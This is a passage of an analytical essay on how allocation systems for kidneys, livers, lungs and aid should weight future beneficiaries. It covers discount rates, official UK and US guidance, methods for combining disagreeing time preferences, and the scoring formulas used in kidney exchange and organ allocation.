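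Descriptivists have two good arguments. The first, described in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* (Robinson 1990), is that a government must respect its citizens' own time preferences. Officials spend other people's money and have no special authority on ethics, so a rate they chose from moral theory would impose their views on everyone else. The second is that funding projects that return less than bonds wastes money. Suppose a £1 million project will produce £1.5 million for people in thirty years, while bonds at 2% would produce £1.8 million. A government that approves the project because it cares about later people leaves them £300,000 worse off than if it had bought the bonds for them.

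The second argument is convincing for money that someone will actually invest, but it doesn't apply to kidneys. The first leaves it unclear which preferences to respect. Robinson notes that respecting citizens' preferences and following the return on investment lead to the same rate only in special circumstances. Quiggin adds that government bonds have paid about 1–2% above inflation over the past century, which growing incomes can explain without any pure time preference, while shares have paid about six percentage points more than bonds. Survey answers imply steeper discounting than bond yields do, and they change with the wording of the question.

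Prescriptivists argue mainly that measuring how much people care about later lives cannot show how much they ought to care. The people most affected also have no say, because someone born a century from now cannot vote, save or answer a survey today. Someone who will be a patient in two years can do all three, so the democratic argument is more persuasive in that case.

Prescriptivists have to decide whose moral argument to use. The economists' answers on pure time preference ranged from 0% to 8%, and one of them wrote that economists have "very little special expertise in knowing the 'right' number". Most of the philosophers chose zero, but there were only 14 of them.

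For an allocator, the choice between survey answers and expert recommendations matters far more than the choice between economists and philosophers. If the five-year rate from the American pollution survey also held over two years, the two-year patient would have a weight of about 0.71, compared with 0.99 under the economists' median δ and 1 under the philosophers'. For the person born in a century, the median respondent's weight was about 0.02, compared with 0.61 for the economists and 1 for the philosophers.

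Most experts reject a strict choice between the two approaches. Four fifths of the economists gave some weight to both, and no philosopher wanted to rely on financial returns alone. One philosopher thought that nobody can say what justice requires until the facts are known. Using both approaches suits an allocator quite well, because its designers can take arrival rates, survival and growth from data and defend δ on moral grounds.

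### Official rates in Britain and the United States

Governments have moved between the two approaches. Until 2003, HM Treasury based the British discount rate on what money would earn in the private sector. It then switched to a rate based on time preference and growing wealth, and has kept that method since.

| Guidance | Money | Health and lives |
|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2026, first 30 years | 3.5% | 1.5% |
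| UK, February 2026, years 31–75 | 3.0% | 1.29% |
| UK, February 2026, years 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.07% |
| Freeman and Groom's advice, June 2026, first 30 years | 3% | 3%, with the money value of health rising by about 2% a year |
| US, Circular A-4 of 2003, restored in 2025 | 3% and 7% | Same rates |

In the February guidance, HM Treasury partly accepted the moral case against pure time preference. It cited Stern's view that such discounting is not defensible when a policy makes large, irreversible transfers from the future to the present. Officials assessing projects longer than 50 years had to repeat the calculation without the 0.5% for pure time preference and explain the difference. An aid fund should not copy the Treasury's rates, which the Treasury warned may not suit aid projects because growth and risk differ so much between countries.

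Freeman and Groom kept the 0.5% in their review but admitted that good estimates of what society prefers are scarce. They would drop the second calculation and instead show how the undiscounted benefits fall over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. This is sensible for an allocator too, because a table of who gets help and when is easier to debate than a rate. Their 2% risk-free rate does not independently support the expert surveys, since both men worked on those surveys and the review drew on expert opinion.

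The reviewers' advice on health would make the effective discount rate on lives about 1% a year (3% minus 2%). A life in thirty years would then have a weight of about 0.75, up from 0.64 under the February health rate.

American regulators use a budget office document called Circular A-4. The 2003 version sets discount rates of 3%, which roughly matches what savers earn on government bonds, and 7%, which matches the pre-tax return on private investment. The office replaced it in 2023 with a version that used 2%, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to reinstate the 2003 version. That version has no lower rate for health, although agencies may add a calculation at a lower positive rate when a rule affects later generations.

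The two American rates produce very different results over long periods. Nesje and colleagues mention that raising the rate from 3% to 7% cut the government's estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide to a seventh of its previous value. Applying the rates directly to lives, with no allowance for a rising value of health, gives the two-year patient a weight of 0.94 at 3% and 0.87 at 7%. One life now would equal about 19 lives of people born a century from now at 3%, and nearly 870 at 7%.

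## Combining judgments that disagree into one weight

Economists mostly give later lives more weight than the public does, and people within each group disagree too. An allocator still needs a single weight for each date. Suppose an aid fund wants to give an equal say to two people, one who discounts lives at 1% a year and one who discounts them at 10%.

### Averaging rates, averaging factors and taking the median

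The fund could average the two rates, which gives 5.5%, or average the two discount factors for each date. Over 10 years the factors are 0.905 and 0.368, and their average of 0.636 corresponds to a rate of about 4.5% a year. Over 100 years, the average corresponds to only 1.7%.

| Delay in years | Factor at 1% | Factor at 10% | Average factor | Rate that gives this average | Factor at the average rate, 5.5% |
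|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.947 | 5.4% | 0.946 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.636 | 4.5% | 0.577 |
| 25 | 0.779 | 0.082 | 0.430 | 3.4% | 0.253 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.00005 | 0.184 | 1.7% | 0.004 |

Averaging discount factors instead of discount rates hardly changes the weight of a life one year from now, but it makes the weight of a life a century from now 45 times as large.

The fund could also take the median. If a third person discounts at 3%, the median is 3% at every delay, whereas averaging the three factors gives 4.0% over 10 years and 2.0% over 100. Freeman and Groom (2014) write in *Positively gamma discounting* that several plausible voting rules, including majority vote, would settle on the median. The median also gives people little reason to exaggerate. If the 10% respondent claims to discount at 50%, both averages move but the median doesn't. But the median ignores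 how strongly the others disagree with it.

Averages also depend on how the survey records the answers. In a person trade-off over 100 years, the more patient of the two original respondents would equate one life now with about 2.7 later lives, and the other with about 22,000. The average is about 11,000, which implies a rate of 9.3%, close to the impatient respondent's. Averaging the discount factors for the same answers gives a rate closer to the patient respondent's. The median of an odd number of answers implies the same rate either way.

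Economists have faced this problem when choosing a discount rate. In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2009) describe two ways to value a project when nobody knows what investments will earn. Averaging the project's present value over the possible returns gives a discount rate that falls towards the lowest return as the time horizon lengthens, while averaging its future value gives a rate that rises towards the highest. They show that both methods give the same falling rate once the planner accounts for how much extra consumption is worth in each scenario.

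Their solution assumes that people adjust their saving to the return they actually get, so it can't settle a moral disagreement about lives. The designer has to choose a common unit instead. Counting a life today as 1 for everybody is natural for a fund that spends today's money, but that choice gives the patient respondent the advantage.

### Why the combined rate falls

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, made the case for averaging factors when the future interest rate is uncertain. At any date, the combined rate is an average of the possible rates, in which each rate counts in proportion to its share of the total remaining weight:

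combined rate at date t = Σ (share of the total weight at t) × (rate)

The fund's two respondents have equal shares at the start, when the combined weight is falling at a rate of 5.5% a year. By year 25, the 10% respondent contributes 0.082 of a total of 0.861, just under a tenth, and the rate is about 1.9%. By year 100, her share is almost nothing and the rate is 1.0%.

Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, explain why this method is appealing when people disagree. Someone with a high discount rate has almost no interest in the distant future, so the method gives more weight to those who do. I think this is only half right, because the impatient respondent does care about the lives that the fund would give up today to help people in a century. She keeps some influence, since averaging her near-zero weight with the other respondent's 0.37 halves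 it, but she can never reduce it by more than half, however long the delay.

Dong and colleagues also measured how much the method of combining answers matters, using survey data from 79,273 people in 76 countries. They calculated the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon, using each person's own time preference and η. The average was about $31 per tonne. When they averaged the preferences first and calculated the cost once, the result was about $5.

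The median person's figure was $7, and the average was $31, higher than 77% of people's figures. A fairly small patient minority therefore accounts for most of the average. The dollar amounts are rough, because the survey asked about people's own rewards and risks, and Dong and colleagues scaled the answers to match the range economists had given for public policy. Under other assumptions, averaging the costs instead of the preferences multiplied the result by 2.7 to 195.

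Weitzman later applied the method to a survey of 2,160 economists, whose recommended rates ranged from −3% to 27%. Freeman and Groom use the positive answers to calculate a combined rate of 4.0% over one year, 2.4% over 100 years and 1.3% over 400. But they point out that the question was ambiguous. It asked which "real interest rate" to use for climate projects, so some economists may have given a moral view and others a forecast.

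If the economists disagree about ethics, asking more of them only measures the disagreement more precisely, and a falling rate is defensible. If they are all forecasting the same interest rate, their errors partly cancel out. With n independent and unbiased forecasts, each with variance σ², the rate over H years is

average forecast − σ²H/(2n)

which barely falls when n is large. Economists read the same papers, so their forecasts aren't independent. But even if all 2,160 contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the rate over 400 years would still be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method.

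An allocator's designers should therefore separate disagreement about forecasts from moral disagreement before combining judgments. They can pool forecasts of survival, arrivals and growth into one best forecast, and use discount factors only for the moral disagreement that remains.

### When a group abandons its plan

Averaging discount factors can make the fund abandon its plans. Suppose it must choose between saving 10 people in year 20 and 12 people in year 25. Today, the 10 count as 4.77 and the 12 count as 5.17, so the fund plans to wait and save the 12. In year 20 it applies the same rule again. The 10 now count as 10 and the 12 count as 9.35, so it saves the 10 instead.

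Neither respondent's preference changes. The one who discounts at 1% a year always values helping 12 people after a five-year wait more than helping 10 without the wait (11.4 against 10), and the one who discounts at 10% always values it less (7.3 against 10). Seen from today, the impatient respondent gives both groups so little weight that she hardly affects the plan. If discounting restarts in year 20, she has an equal say again. A group can therefore reverse its plans even if each member discounts at a constant rate, rather than one that falls with the delay.

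Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish time consistency from time invariance. A group is time consistent if the plan it thinks best today is still the one it thinks best when the later dates arrive. It is time invariant if it ranks options with the same delays, measured from the moment it decides, the same way whenever it decides. A person with a constant discount rate has both properties, but a group that adds up its members' discounted well-being cannot have both if members with different rates all keep some influence.

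To be time consistent, the group has to change how much each member counts:

member's weight in year t = (starting weight) × exp(−rt), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

In year 20, the patient respondent has a weight of 0.86 and the impatient one 0.14. The 12 people then count as 10.8, and the fund keeps to its plan. But the patient respondent has six times as much say as the impatient one, and by year 50 she has ninety times as much. To be time invariant, the fund would have to keep both weights at 0.5 and accept the reversals.

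Millner and Heal give an example that favours consistency. Twin sisters inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each half. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner considers only the two sisters and the money that is left, and so takes part of Bertha's savings and gives it to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

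Their other example is a country that discovers oil. Each generation decides how much to extract, based on its own views about later generations. They expect time invariance in this case because different people decide each time and earlier generations have no vote. This is a prediction about how countries behave, and they don't claim that countries should behave this way.

A good rule for an allocator is to fix the weights to calendar dates while one panel's answers are in force, and to restart them only when it surveys a new panel. In a clinic, respondents who discount the future less would gain only a little influence over time, since after two years the 1% respondent counts only 1.2 times as much as the 10% one.

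### Impossibility results

Several theorems show that no method of combining different discount rates has every property a designer might want. These results depend on assumptions, and a designer can often drop one of them.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider people who discount at constant but different rates and must share one stream of benefits. They prove that any efficient method of choosing the stream is time inconsistent unless one person always decides. A method is efficient if it never picks an option when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. Millner and Heal reply that the proof also assumes time invariance, and that a group can be consistent if its members' weights change with the calendar date.

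Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose for a group. Three quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But every question was a one-off choice between fixed streams of payments, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would abandon a plan after its first payment.

Voting doesn't avoid the problem either. Jackson and Yariv show that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when programmes spread their benefits over several dates. This can't happen if each programme helps people at a single date and everyone discounts at a constant rate, because the person with the median rate is then always on the winning side.

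The economist Kenneth Arrow outlined a theorem in the last week of his life, and Milgrom (2024) completed the proof in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*. The theorem assumes that everyone has a different discount factor, that the policy depends only on the present state of the world, and that any state can follow any other, so the date can't be inferred from the state. Under these conditions, every efficient policy is one person's favourite.

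A fund that uses the median respondent's discount rate is following one person, but everyone's answers determine who that person is. An allocator can also track the date, and Milgrom notes that if the state can include the date, an efficient policy can favour impatient people early on and patient people later.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a similar result for AI agents. The theorem assumes that:

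- each objective, and the combination, follows the standard rules of rational choice under uncertainty;
- each is time consistent;
- the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is;
- every objective has some influence, and the method works for any set of objectives.

No combination can satisfy all of this if it judges options only by the current state. Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that values both play, which it discounts steeply, and work, which it discounts mildly. Playing once and then working forever has the highest value of the plans compared, 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which has the lowest value, 1.00.

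The remedy is to give the agent a memory. After each step, the program multiplies the weight on each objective by that objective's discount factor, which requires storing only one extra number per objective. Millner and Heal derive the same changing weights. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) shows that memory can be necessary even with just two people who receive identical rewards at every step.

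Memory makes the first decision-maker's preferences binding forever, which is hard to justify if later people want something else. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which mixes the old weights with fresh ones at each step so the original preferences gradually fade. In an example where tastes also change, keeping 95% of the old weights at each step gave the first decision-maker 3.163 out of a possible 3.200. This seems a decent compromise for a fund that expects to survey new people every few years.

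### Majorities and minorities

An allocator usually learns several weights at once, such as those for age, years of life gained and time until treatment. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million choices that 1.3 million people made about whom a self-driving car should spare. It fitted a list of weights to each voter's choices and averaged the lists.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, modelled how this averaging affects minorities. In their model, everyone within a group has the same list of weights, everyone's list has the same overall size, and a minority has less influence the more it disagrees with the majority. Under their formula, a minority of 30% that agrees with the majority on half of all cases gets its way in 26% of the disputed ones. That figure falls to 13% if the groups agree on a sixth of cases,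 and to 4% if they agree on one case in eighteen.

These figures apply when people answer honestly. If people answer strategically, the majority can exaggerate its views to cancel out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups settle into stable strategies, the majority wins every dispute. If the system instead takes the median of each weight separately, the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

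Averaging respondents' discount factors into a single factor gives a patient minority more influence than an impatient minority of the same size. Suppose 30% of respondents discount at 1% a year and the rest at 10%. Over 100 years, the average factor makes one life now worth about 9 later lives, compared with 22,000 for the majority alone. If 30% discount at 10% and the rest at 1%, the minority raises the number of later lives only from 2.7 to 3.9. The median factor matches the majority's in both cases.

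Feffer and colleagues also consider picking one respondent at random and following her answers. A minority of 30% then gets its way 30% of the time, and nobody gains by lying. The obvious objection is that a life-and-death decision shouldn't depend on a random draw. An aid fund could achieve something similar without a lottery by letting each group direct its share of the budget, but a clinic couldn't do this with a kidney, because it can't be divided.

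### Different preferences in kidney exchange

In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) tested a random method on simulated exchanges. In an earlier study, Freedman and others had asked 289 people to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking and history of cancer, and had combined the answers into one score for each of eight types of patient. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a similar patient who drank heavily scored 0.10. The matching program used the scores only to break ties between sets of trades that gave the same number of people a kidney, but it still almost always matched patients of the highest-scoring type.

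Freedman's newer program fits a distribution of preferences to the same answers. When a pair joins the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Most draws favour the popular types, but some don't, so unpopular patients have a better chance of receiving a kidney.

| Method | Average rank of matched patients (1 = most preferred, 8 = least), median of 50 simulated runs |
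|---|---|
| Equal weights for all patients | 4.06 |
| One score for each type | 3.66 |
| Weights drawn from the distribution | 3.24 |

All three methods matched about 62% of patients. The ranks make the new method look better than it is, because Freedman measured them with the same random draws that the program used to choose the matches. Matching rates for the eight types were closer together under the new method than under the single score, and this result is more convincing.

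Drawing the weight on future patients at random would be awkward. An allocator might hold a donor for a later patient under one draw and then give the kidney to someone else under the next, so the later patient would have waited for nothing. It would be better to draw once for each donor and keep the result until the transplant.

### Whether experts should count for more

Freedman suggests perhaps giving more influence to doctors, policy-makers and people in the exchange, since the public knows little about transplants. This is a good reason to rely on doctors for forecasts, such as how long a patient can wait, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much a later patient matters. Doctors may know better than the public what a year on dialysis is like, but a short briefing could give survey respondents some of that knowledge.

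Giving experts even a small share in the average can change the combined weight a lot. The median American respondent valued a life 100 years from now at about 0.02 of a life now, while the economists' median pure time preference implies 0.61. If the fund averages these weights and gives the economists' a 10% share, one life now equals about 12 later lives, instead of 44 under the respondent's weight alone. Designers who want experts to have only a modest influence should calculate this ratio before choosing a share.

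The result also depends on how much weight each person or country gets. Dong and colleagues' figure of $31 per tonne of carbon comes from giving every person in the world one vote. It rises to $34 if each country gets one vote, to $43 if countries are weighted by the size of their economies, and to $55 if poor countries, where a dollar matters more, get more weight.

### Speaking for people who cannot be asked

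Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet, so some planners ask living people to speak for them. Future Design, a Japanese movement associated with the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, uses this approach. The town of Yahaba, for example, asked some residents to imagine living there in 2060 and to argue for the people of that time.

In a 2017 laboratory game run by Kamijo and colleagues, small groups chose between a larger payment that left less for the groups after them and a smaller payment that didn't. They chose the smaller payment 28% of the time. When one member was assigned to represent the later groups, they chose it 60% of the time.

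The role clearly changes choices, but it doesn't show how much weight later people should have. Participants may simply have done what the experimenters asked. A lawyer can argue well for a client without telling the judge how much the client's interests should count. The number of representatives also affects the outcome, and the method provides no way to choose that number. Role-players seem more useful for pointing out needs that a panel might overlook. A fair panel would also have someone speak for the patients now waiting.

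Millner and Heal describe an approach that needs no representatives. The planner adds up everyone's lifetime well-being, whenever they are born, and disregards living people's opinions about how much later generations matter. But the planner must still choose each generation's weight on moral grounds, so this approach replaces the survey with an argument like those about pure time preference.

Many future beneficiaries are alive today and can answer for themselves. A clinic could survey people with early kidney disease, who may need a transplant in five years, and compare their answers with those of patients already on the waiting list. Both groups have a stake in the outcome, so the clinic should also ask people who have no kidney disease.

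## Building the weight into an allocation system

Once designers have chosen a weight, they have to write it into the program that picks who receives the good. The clearest example of the whole process is the kidney exchange study whose 289 sets of answers Freedman later reused to draw weights at random. Every patient in that study needs a kidney now, so it has no time weight, but a designer could follow most of the same steps.

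### From choices between patients to a matching program

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked 100 people which facts about a patient a kidney policy morally ought to consider. Each person named four facts that should count and four that shouldn't. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Aspects of health that people seem to control, such as diet and drug use, received 53 and 5, and other aspects of health 44 and 9. Having dependants was a distant fourth, so the researchers kept the top three. (The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its lead.)

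They then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. For each pair, all 289 participants chose who should get the only kidney.

The Bradley–Terry model turns choices like these into scores. It treats each comparison as a contest, gives each kind of patient i a positive score pᵢ, and assumes that

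chance of choosing i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A program finds the scores that make the 8,092 recorded choices most likely. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1. A patient who scores 0.236 should lose to the top patient in 81% of choices between them (1/1.236). The last column of the table lists an alternative set of scores that the researchers tested later.

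| Kind of patient | Bradley–Terry score | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| 30, rarely drank, past cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drank heavily, past cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drank, past cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
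| 70, drank heavily, past cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version that builds each score from the three attributes. The published table seems to list this version's values in the wrong rows, because the multiplication only works if they are reordered. With the values in that order, both versions rank the eight kinds of patient identically.

The matching program runs twice. It first finds the largest number of patients, Q, who could receive a kidney from the current pool. It then searches the sets of trades that reach Q and picks the one with the highest total score. The program therefore never saves one high-scoring patient instead of two others. The researchers rightly used the scores only to break ties, because they had never asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients.

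In 20 simulated five-year runs, the program matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. With the scores, however, the highest-scoring kind of patient received a kidney nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of this effect was in pairs that are hard to match because they have a type O patient or a type AB donor. The program matched other pairs at about the same high rate either way.

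### Why order was enough there, and isn't for a time weight

When Freedman and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry scores with the evenly spaced ones, almost nothing changed. The order of the scores mattered much more than their size.

This makes sense for a tie-breaker, because in most ties one patient takes another's place, and the higher score wins whether the gap is 0.9 or 0.001. The size of the gap matters only when the program has to compare combinations of patients. For example, if it can match either the top and bottom kinds of patient or the second and third, the top and bottom pair wins by 1.003 to 0.339 under the Bradley–Terry scores, but the other pair wins by 1.997 to 1.993 under the evenly spaced scores. Such cases were apparently too rare to affect the results.

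The system multiplies each later benefit by a time weight and compares the result with the benefit it could provide today. Under a weight of either 0.99 or 0.70, a present patient comes ahead of an identical later one. But if waiting would save 1.3 people instead of 1, the system should wait under the 0.99 weight (1.29 against 1) and treat now under the 0.70 weight (0.91 against 1).

A designer also can't get a time weight by running the Bradley–Terry model on choices between one present and one later patient. Suppose every respondent thinks that a life in two years counts for 99% of a life today. They would all choose the present patient, and the later patient's fitted score would fall to zero. If 70% chose the present patient, the score would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, whether they cared a little or a lot about the delay. The model measures how many people share a preference, which is a poor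 guide to how strong it is. To measure strength, the survey has to vary the number of people helped, as a person trade-off does.

### The objective with a time weight

An allocator with a time weight chooses the plan with the highest value of

V = Σₜ D(t) × P(t) × B(t)

where the sum runs over all dates t. D(t) is the discount factor, P(t) is the chance that the patient arrives, survives and gets the treatment, and B(t) is the benefit if all that happens. P and B are forecasts. D contains only the moral weight.

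Suppose a clinic can pay for one transplant now, or spend the money on equipment that will be ready in two years and has a 65% chance of making two transplants possible. Before discounting, the later option is worth 2 × 0.65, or 1.3 expected transplants. At 16.8% a year, the median rate over five years in the American pollution survey, the discount factor for two years is 0.71 and the later option is worth 0.93, so the clinic should treat the patient now. At 0.5%, the economists' median for pure time preference, the factor is 0.99 and the later option is worth 1.29, so the clinic should wait.

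The two options tie when 1.3 × exp(−2r) = 1, which gives

r = ln(1.3)/2 = 13.1% a year

The clinic therefore only needs to know whether the rate is above or below about 13%, and few of the economists or philosophers who answered the expert surveys would find that hard to decide. In general, if waiting T years yields R times as much expected benefit, the break-even rate is ln(R)/T.

| Expected benefit of waiting, compared with acting now | Half a year | 2 years | 10 years |
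|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 19% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1.3 times | 52% | 13% | 2.6% |
| 2 times | 139% | 35% | 6.9% |

The half-year rates are all above the 16.8% from the pollution survey, and the ten-year rates lie between the economists' 0.5% and the public's 11% for that delay.

In a system like FutureMatch, the discount factor D belongs in the goal used to score each simulated run. A transplant at date t adds D(t) × B(t) to the run's score. D is fixed to calendar dates to prevent plan reversals.

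### Counting the same doubt twice

The formula gives the wrong result if the weight already includes a forecast. A respondent might think that lives count equally at every date but that a later programme has only a 65% chance of working. If asked for a trade-off, she would want 1.54 later lives for each life now. Her answer implies a weight of 0.65, or a rate of 21.5% a year over two years.

If the clinic's system uses that weight, it multiplies by the 65% chance again:

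2 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.845

The system treats the patient now, based on the answer of a respondent who values the later option at 1.3 and would have waited. The mistake is easy to miss because the survey result and the forecast may each be accurate.

The remedy is to ask respondents for that chance in the survey and divide their weights by it. Here, 0.65/0.65 gives her original weight of 1. The correction assumes that people multiply value by probability, which many participants in the experiments by Law and colleagues plainly didn't do, but it is still better than no correction.

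Even a modest correction could change the clinic's decision. In the Maryland survey, correcting for one such forecast lowered the 25-year rate by about a fifth. Lowering the 16.8% rate by the same proportion would raise the value of waiting from 0.93 to 0.99, almost a tie. Since that survey's correction was incomplete, a full correction could well make waiting the better choice.

### Adding a waiting-time goal

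Kahng tried a different way of accounting for time in a forecasting system. He built a simplified version of FutureMatch that allowed only swaps, and he added the goal of keeping the average stay in the exchange short.

Days and transplants have different units, so Kahng first measured how much each varied across simulated runs, then expressed both in standard deviations. The search program minimised

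score = a × (average stay) − (1 − a) × (number of matches)

with a set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Each simulation had 500 pairs arriving over 1,000 time steps. Kahng tested six death rates, from 0.001 to 0.05 per step, and evaluated each set of potentials on 5,000 new simulations.

At the three lowest death rates, the versions that gave more weight to time generally kept people in the exchange for less time and made about as many matches. At the higher rates, there was no clear pattern. This is unsurprising, because at a death rate of 0.05 the average patient survives 20 steps and one pair arrives every two steps, so the pool holds at most about ten pairs at once. The program then has few choices to make, whatever it is set to optimize.

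Kahng describes the findings as not especially strong, which is fair because the differences were small and the search program often failed to settle on a final set of potentials. Still, it is encouraging that shorter stays worsened the results so little in a favorable setting.

A more serious problem with the goal is that a patient's early death improves the average. Kahng averaged the time until people left the exchange, whether they left with a transplant or died. He notes that a program might therefore learn to match long-lived patients and let short-lived ones die. An allocator with a waiting-time goal should count deaths separately.

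Setting a to 0.5 also implies an exchange rate between days of waiting and lives that nobody has chosen. If matches vary by 6 from run to run and the average stay by 3 steps, equal weights make one match worth half a step off everyone's stay. If matches varied by 12, one match would be worth only a quarter of a step, even though nobody's values had changed. Asking people for the exchange rate directly would be better.

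A waiting-time goal also can't replace a discount factor. It treats a patient who joins in 2027 the same as one who joins in 2037 if both wait six months. A discount factor tied to the date gives the 2037 patient less weight, however short the wait. The designers may want either or both, but they should know which they are setting.

### Cut-off dates as hidden weights

Designers can also discount the future without writing down a rate. If a system counts benefits only up to a certain date, it gives all later benefits a weight of zero.

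Britain's scheme for offering livers, in use since 2018, ranks patients by a transplant benefit score. The score is how much of the next five years a patient can expect to live with the liver, minus how much they can expect to live without it. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 4 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 2 years without and 10 with.

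| How the system counts years gained | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 31 | 8 |
| Discounted at 0.5% a year | 28.1 | 7.8 |
| Discounted at 5% a year | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| Discounted at 16.8% a year | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Only the first five years | 1 | 3 |

The cut-off gives the older patient three times the score of the younger one, who would gain nearly four times as many years. Even the highest median rate from the pollution survey only makes their scores equal.

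The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage in the real scheme. If most patients would survive most of the five years with a new liver, the score depends mainly on how soon they would die without one, and younger people tend to survive longer. An uncertain estimate of the years after the fifth would surely be more accurate than counting them as zero, though the scheme's designers had a decent reason for the limit, since survival predictions become less accurate further into the future.

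The American score for lungs has two such limits. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's allocation rules, publishes the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). For patients aged 12 and over, they are

urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − L/365) − 1)/24

survival points = 23.61 × A/1,826

L is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and A is the number expected in the five years after one. A patient expected to live for half the year without a transplant gets 3.9 urgency points, and one expected to live for a tenth of it gets 16.8. A patient certain to survive the year gets none, even if they would die a month later. Each expected year of life after the transplant adds 4.7 points, up to five years.

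Children receive 18.9 extra points, as many as four more years of expected survival would add, which offsets the five-year limit for them but not for a 25-year-old. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, one transplant employee suggested shortening the limit to four or three years to give older candidates a better chance. The length of the limit evidently affects who gets lungs, so the network should justify it as openly as it does the percentages.

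Simulations that stop after a fixed period have the same problem. Suppose a programme will save the same number of lives every year forever. At a discount rate of 0.5% a year, a five-year simulation leaves out 97.5% of the weighted total, while at 16.8% it leaves out 43%. This does little harm in a kidney exchange if today's matches barely affect the pool in five years' time. But an aid fund that tested its spending plans this way would always find that it should spend everything before the simulation stopped.

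### How the American network surveyed values

The lung score is part of a larger plan called continuous distribution, which replaces tiers, like those in the heart policy, with a single score for each patient. Each factor counts for a stated percentage of that score.

Tiers can hide how much each factor counts. Farr (2022) reports that when the network reviewed its old lung policy, it found that being close to the donor had made up 81% of the effective score. To set the new percentages, the network asked people to compare the factors directly.

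*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) describes how this worked for kidneys. Between January and March 2022, 431 people compared pairs of patient descriptions, such as a patient who can no longer have dialysis and one who has waited 10 to 15 years. They rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). The eight factors made 28 pairs, as in the study by Freedman and colleagues.

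The method, known as the analytic hierarchy process, finds the percentages that best fit these ratings. If someone rates urgency as three times as important as waiting time and six times as important as distance, and waiting time as twice as important as distance, the weights are 67%, 22% and 11%. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, it uses people's ratings of how strong their preferences are. But the scale stops at 9, so it could not directly express the median American's view that one life now is worth 44 in a century.

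Medical urgency ranked highest and distance lowest. Larkin warns that this was not a public opinion survey. Of the participants, 65% worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and about 1% came from the general public and others. The report also includes results with all six groups counted equally, which gives a handful of people as much say as some 280 hospital professionals.

The kidney committee planned to consider these results alongside its own priorities and the law, then choose several sets of weights to simulate. The network ran a similar exercise for livers. Valapour reports that before settling on weights for lungs, the committee wanted further analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and distance would affect patients.

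None of the eight kidney factors concerns people who will join the list later. Waiting time measures only how long current patients have already waited. The lung score indirectly protects some later patients by giving type O patients 4.7 points and type AB patients none, much like the potentials for hearts. But nobody asked the participants how much next year's patients should count.

### Where the American policy stands

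The lung score took effect in March 2023. Early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026). But the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, also saw a rise in organs going to people ahead of others who ranked higher.

In July 2025 HRSA paused new work on continuous distribution for every organ except lungs. According to the board's minutes (OPTN, 2025), many members thought this unwise, and one asked why the agency had informed the new board instead of consulting it. The kidney project stopped that month. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, gave limited money and more urgent safety work as the main reasons. Before resuming, the network would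 have to submit plans for reducing out-of-order lung transplants and for monitoring the next organ.

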